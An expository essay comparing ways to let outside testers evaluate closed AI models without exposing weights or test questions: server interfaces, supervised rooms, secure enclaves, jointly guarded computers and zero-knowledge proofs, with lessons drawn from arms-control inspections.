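Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that testing a closed model has put one side at risk, because either the testers handed over their questions or the developer handed over its weights. In practice the testers have usually handed over their questions, as British officials did in 2023 when they accepted a promise that developers would not log their tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers'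 independence and results are hard to trust when their tests are not kept private.

The developer wants to watch the testers to be sure they are not stealing anything, but the testers do not want the developer to see their questions. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the questions secret and strictly limiting what the test can report, perhaps to "pass" or "fail". A thousand such results carry 1,000 bits of information, while the weights in the example fill 1.6 trillion bits, so no choice of questions could extract the weights. However, 1,000 bits would be enough to reveal some training settings.

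This limit keeps testers from seeing why a model failed. In the joint tests of 2024, an agent submitted correct answers in the wrong format, which British staff would have missed if they had seen only "fail".

### What goes in and what comes out

The table compares five ways to let outsiders check a model without handing everything over.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the two sides must trust |
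|---|---|---|---|
| Interface on the developer's servers | Testers' prompts, training examples or analysis code | Answers, scores or the results of the analysis | The developer's software, its promises about logs and its limits on output |
| Supervised room | Inspectors and their questions | Approved notes, and whatever the inspectors remember | That the files on show are genuine, and that the escorts are alert |
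| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights, questions and code | Results that both sides agreed to release | The chip's maker and the software inside the enclave |
| Jointly guarded computers | Weights, data and training records | A short finding | Each side's own guards, and its checks on the equipment |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights, and the computation to prove | A result and a proof | The mathematics, and that the proof covers the right computation |

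### Interfaces on the developer's servers

Developers can protect an interface with ordinary security measures. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire, permissions limited to what each tester needs, and records of who connected and what they did. The server can also run the analysis itself, to stop testers from solving for the model's weights. A tester who wants to train a probe on the model's activations would submit the code, and the server would return the probe's accuracy but not the activations.

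EleutherAI, a research group, tried a similar approach with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, to examine a language model's non-public training dataset. They used OpenMined's program PySyft, which lets people run approved code on data they cannot see.

This approach needs no new hardware, so a developer and a friendly institute could use it now. But it gives little assurance to an inspector who suspects the developer of cheating, because the developer controls the software that reports the results.

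### Supervised rooms and managed access

Some evidence is easier to examine in person. An inspector could read training code on an isolated screen at the developer's office, with an escort present. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening. Baker and colleagues say that in nuclear arms control, the host's representatives have accompanied inspectors continuously for decades.

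A supervised room protects weights well, since nobody can memorise 200 gigabytes, but it does little to protect methods, because an expert who reads the code may remember its best idea. The host could ask for inspectors who know less about AI, but they would be more likely to overlook a deception hidden in the code.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for this kind of compromise, which it calls managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. Logging off computers is reasonable at a chemical plant, where the main evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but at a data centre it would block access to the evidence, which is on the computers.

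Iraq and the UN tried a similar compromise. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and in late 1997 Iraq refused to let them into its presidential sites. On 23 February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, signed a memorandum that settled the dispute for a time. It allowed the inspectors into eight sites but required senior diplomats to go with them. The first visits took place that spring.

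Iraq's cooperation had collapsed by the end of the year. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection programme to eavesdrop on Iraq. Diplomats could watch inspectors inside a palace but could not control what else a government did with the inspectors' equipment and information. The delay also gave Iraq months to move anything it wanted to hide. An AI developer could delete files during a much shorter delay, so an AI treaty would need to settle the terms of managed access before the first inspection.

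### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about the software it is running. A test then works as follows:

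1. One side starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes.
2. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted. Each side also approves the code that the other wants to run.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever is entitled to it, and shuts down.

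The third step is awkward if the code is secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side does not need to read every line.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early trial in which UK AISI and Anthropic took part. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for a secret Anthropic model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

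OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the 2024 trial protected no real secrets. The first test to protect real secrets came in August 2026, using Google DeepMind's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent group, used questions supplied by the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. The testers did not see the weights, and Google did not see the questions or the model's answers.

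The protection was weaker than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects secrets only if the cloud operator and the chip's maker do not work together to break it, and here the cloud operator was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so the testers could not inspect it or hold it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The arrangement still gave the testers much more protection than a promise not to keep logs, but they had to trust Google in several places.

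Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5 percent, a figure they took from Nvidia and did not measure in the trial. Legal agreements and code review were a greater burden. The trial used a single H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between those chips could leak secrets about a model's design. The earlier trial's team had already identified this problem.

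An enclave also does not prove that the developer supplied the right model. A developer could upload a weaker one, and the chip's signed report on the software that ran it would still be accurate. For a treaty, the enclave would have to hash the weights as well, so that the verifier could compare that hash with the commitment in the training record.

Rival states would struggle to agree on whose chips to use. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese developer would have to trust that the US government could not obtain their keys or exploit a hidden flaw. Huawei has developed or announced its own version, but American inspectors would have the same reason to distrust it. The state that hosts the enclave could also attack the hardware directly. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

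### Computers that both sides guard

Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and operates inside a space the inspected party controls. The verifier protects the machines from tampering so it can trust their results. The inspected party makes sure only the agreed finding leaves. It can monitor every wire, search people at the exit, watch the operators' screens and surround the room with metal to block radio signals. An operator could take a bribe, but a developer already runs that risk in its own data centres.

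The cluster need not be large. In the replay example, the 100 H100 chips that do the checking would cost $3 million at $30,000 each, compared with $300 million for the 10,000 that did the training. Guards, a building and equipment checks would add to that, but a treaty organisation could probably afford them.

Choosing the verifier's chips is harder. If the verifier uses the same type as the developer, a government that makes its own chips could hide a flaw in them that falsifies the results. If the verifier uses chips it trusts, the developer has to convert its code to run on them. Imitating the developer's chips in software would avoid both problems, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that it would be on the order of 10,000 times more expensive, which limits it to very small checks.

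The inspected party, in turn, worries that the machines in the verifier's cluster contain a hidden transmitter or storage device. It could scan the machines and take apart a random sample. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building such clusters as future work, and fully checking the hardware would also require research.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust anyone's chips. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights. It can then prove, for example, that the model with those weights gave a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such systems work and how much overhead they add.

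The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations and has to convince the verifier that all of them hold. A common tool for this, the sumcheck protocol, checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the developer replies with a short formula that has to fit its previous reply. A developer that began with a false total would have to keep its replies consistent without being able to predict the verifier's numbers, and would almost certainly fail by the last round.

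The verifier can check a proof in seconds or less, but the developer may need far longer to produce it. One system took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a text of 2,048 tokens. Another needed 150 seconds to prove each token from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours.

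Proof times may be falling fast. Xia and colleagues also list a figure from a company called Attestable of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. At that speed, the same answer would take about nine seconds, though they warn that the systems differ too much for direct comparison. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated proofs of models' answers as still needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied sold them.

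Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Proving a single step of light fine-tuning took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the 17-day run in the replay example, proving the whole run would take its 10,000 chips about 47 years, and proving only the 60 sampled segments would take more than three months.

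Like a replay, a proof shows only that the declared code ran correctly. Someone must still read the code, so the developer again has to protect its methods from a human reader.

### What RUSI recommends

In a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues make recommendations for private testers of closed models. They want developers, testers and governments to use the same names for levels of access, perhaps AL1 to AL3, and to agree which level each kind of test needs. Testers would ask only for the access a test requires, and developers would build systems that make it difficult to take anything more. Both would work with cybersecurity specialists and agree in advance how to handle a breach or a dangerous discovery. Companies would share reports of incidents, so that experience could gradually replace the experts' estimates of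 risk.

The report also lists specific controls. Before granting access, a developer would have the tester's security assessed. During the test, it would require strong login checks, log each session and prevent anyone from exporting the weights. Afterwards, accounts would expire automatically and testers would destroy the data they held.

Most of this is sensible and possible today. But the controls favour the developer, which is perhaps unsurprising given that Google supported the project. Logging sessions and reviewing query patterns would expose the questions that testers want to hide. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves mainly to protect developers' weights and information, although the 2026 trial used one to protect the testers as well. Many of the other controls are contract terms, which work when both sides answer to the same courts but would mean little between rival states.

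### At home and between rivals

A government that tests a company on its own territory can already use an interface for most experiments and a supervised room for code and documents, and it can punish by law a tester who steals or a company that lies. Enclaves are ready for small models when both sides cooperate. They would help with UK AISI's old problem of keeping its test questions secret, provided that someone other than the developer ran the cloud service. Extending them to the largest models is an engineering task that may take years.

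Interfaces fail between rival states because the inspected party controls the answers. Today's enclaves fail because one side or the other will distrust the chip. Jointly guarded computers are the most promising option for checking weights and training records, since each side relies on its own guards. The parties could start building them with existing chips, but they would need years of testing by people trying to cheat before they could trust the results. Zero-knowledge proofs may become useful for checking individual answers sooner than for checking training.

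Secrets are still least protected when inspectors read the code. Rivals could limit the harm by letting a few agreed inspectors read it under escort, or by running automatic checks on the guarded computers once researchers have developed reliable checks. A state could therefore protect its weights almost completely and still have to reveal some of its training methods. Whether it would accept that depends on how much of a lead it thinks those methods give it.
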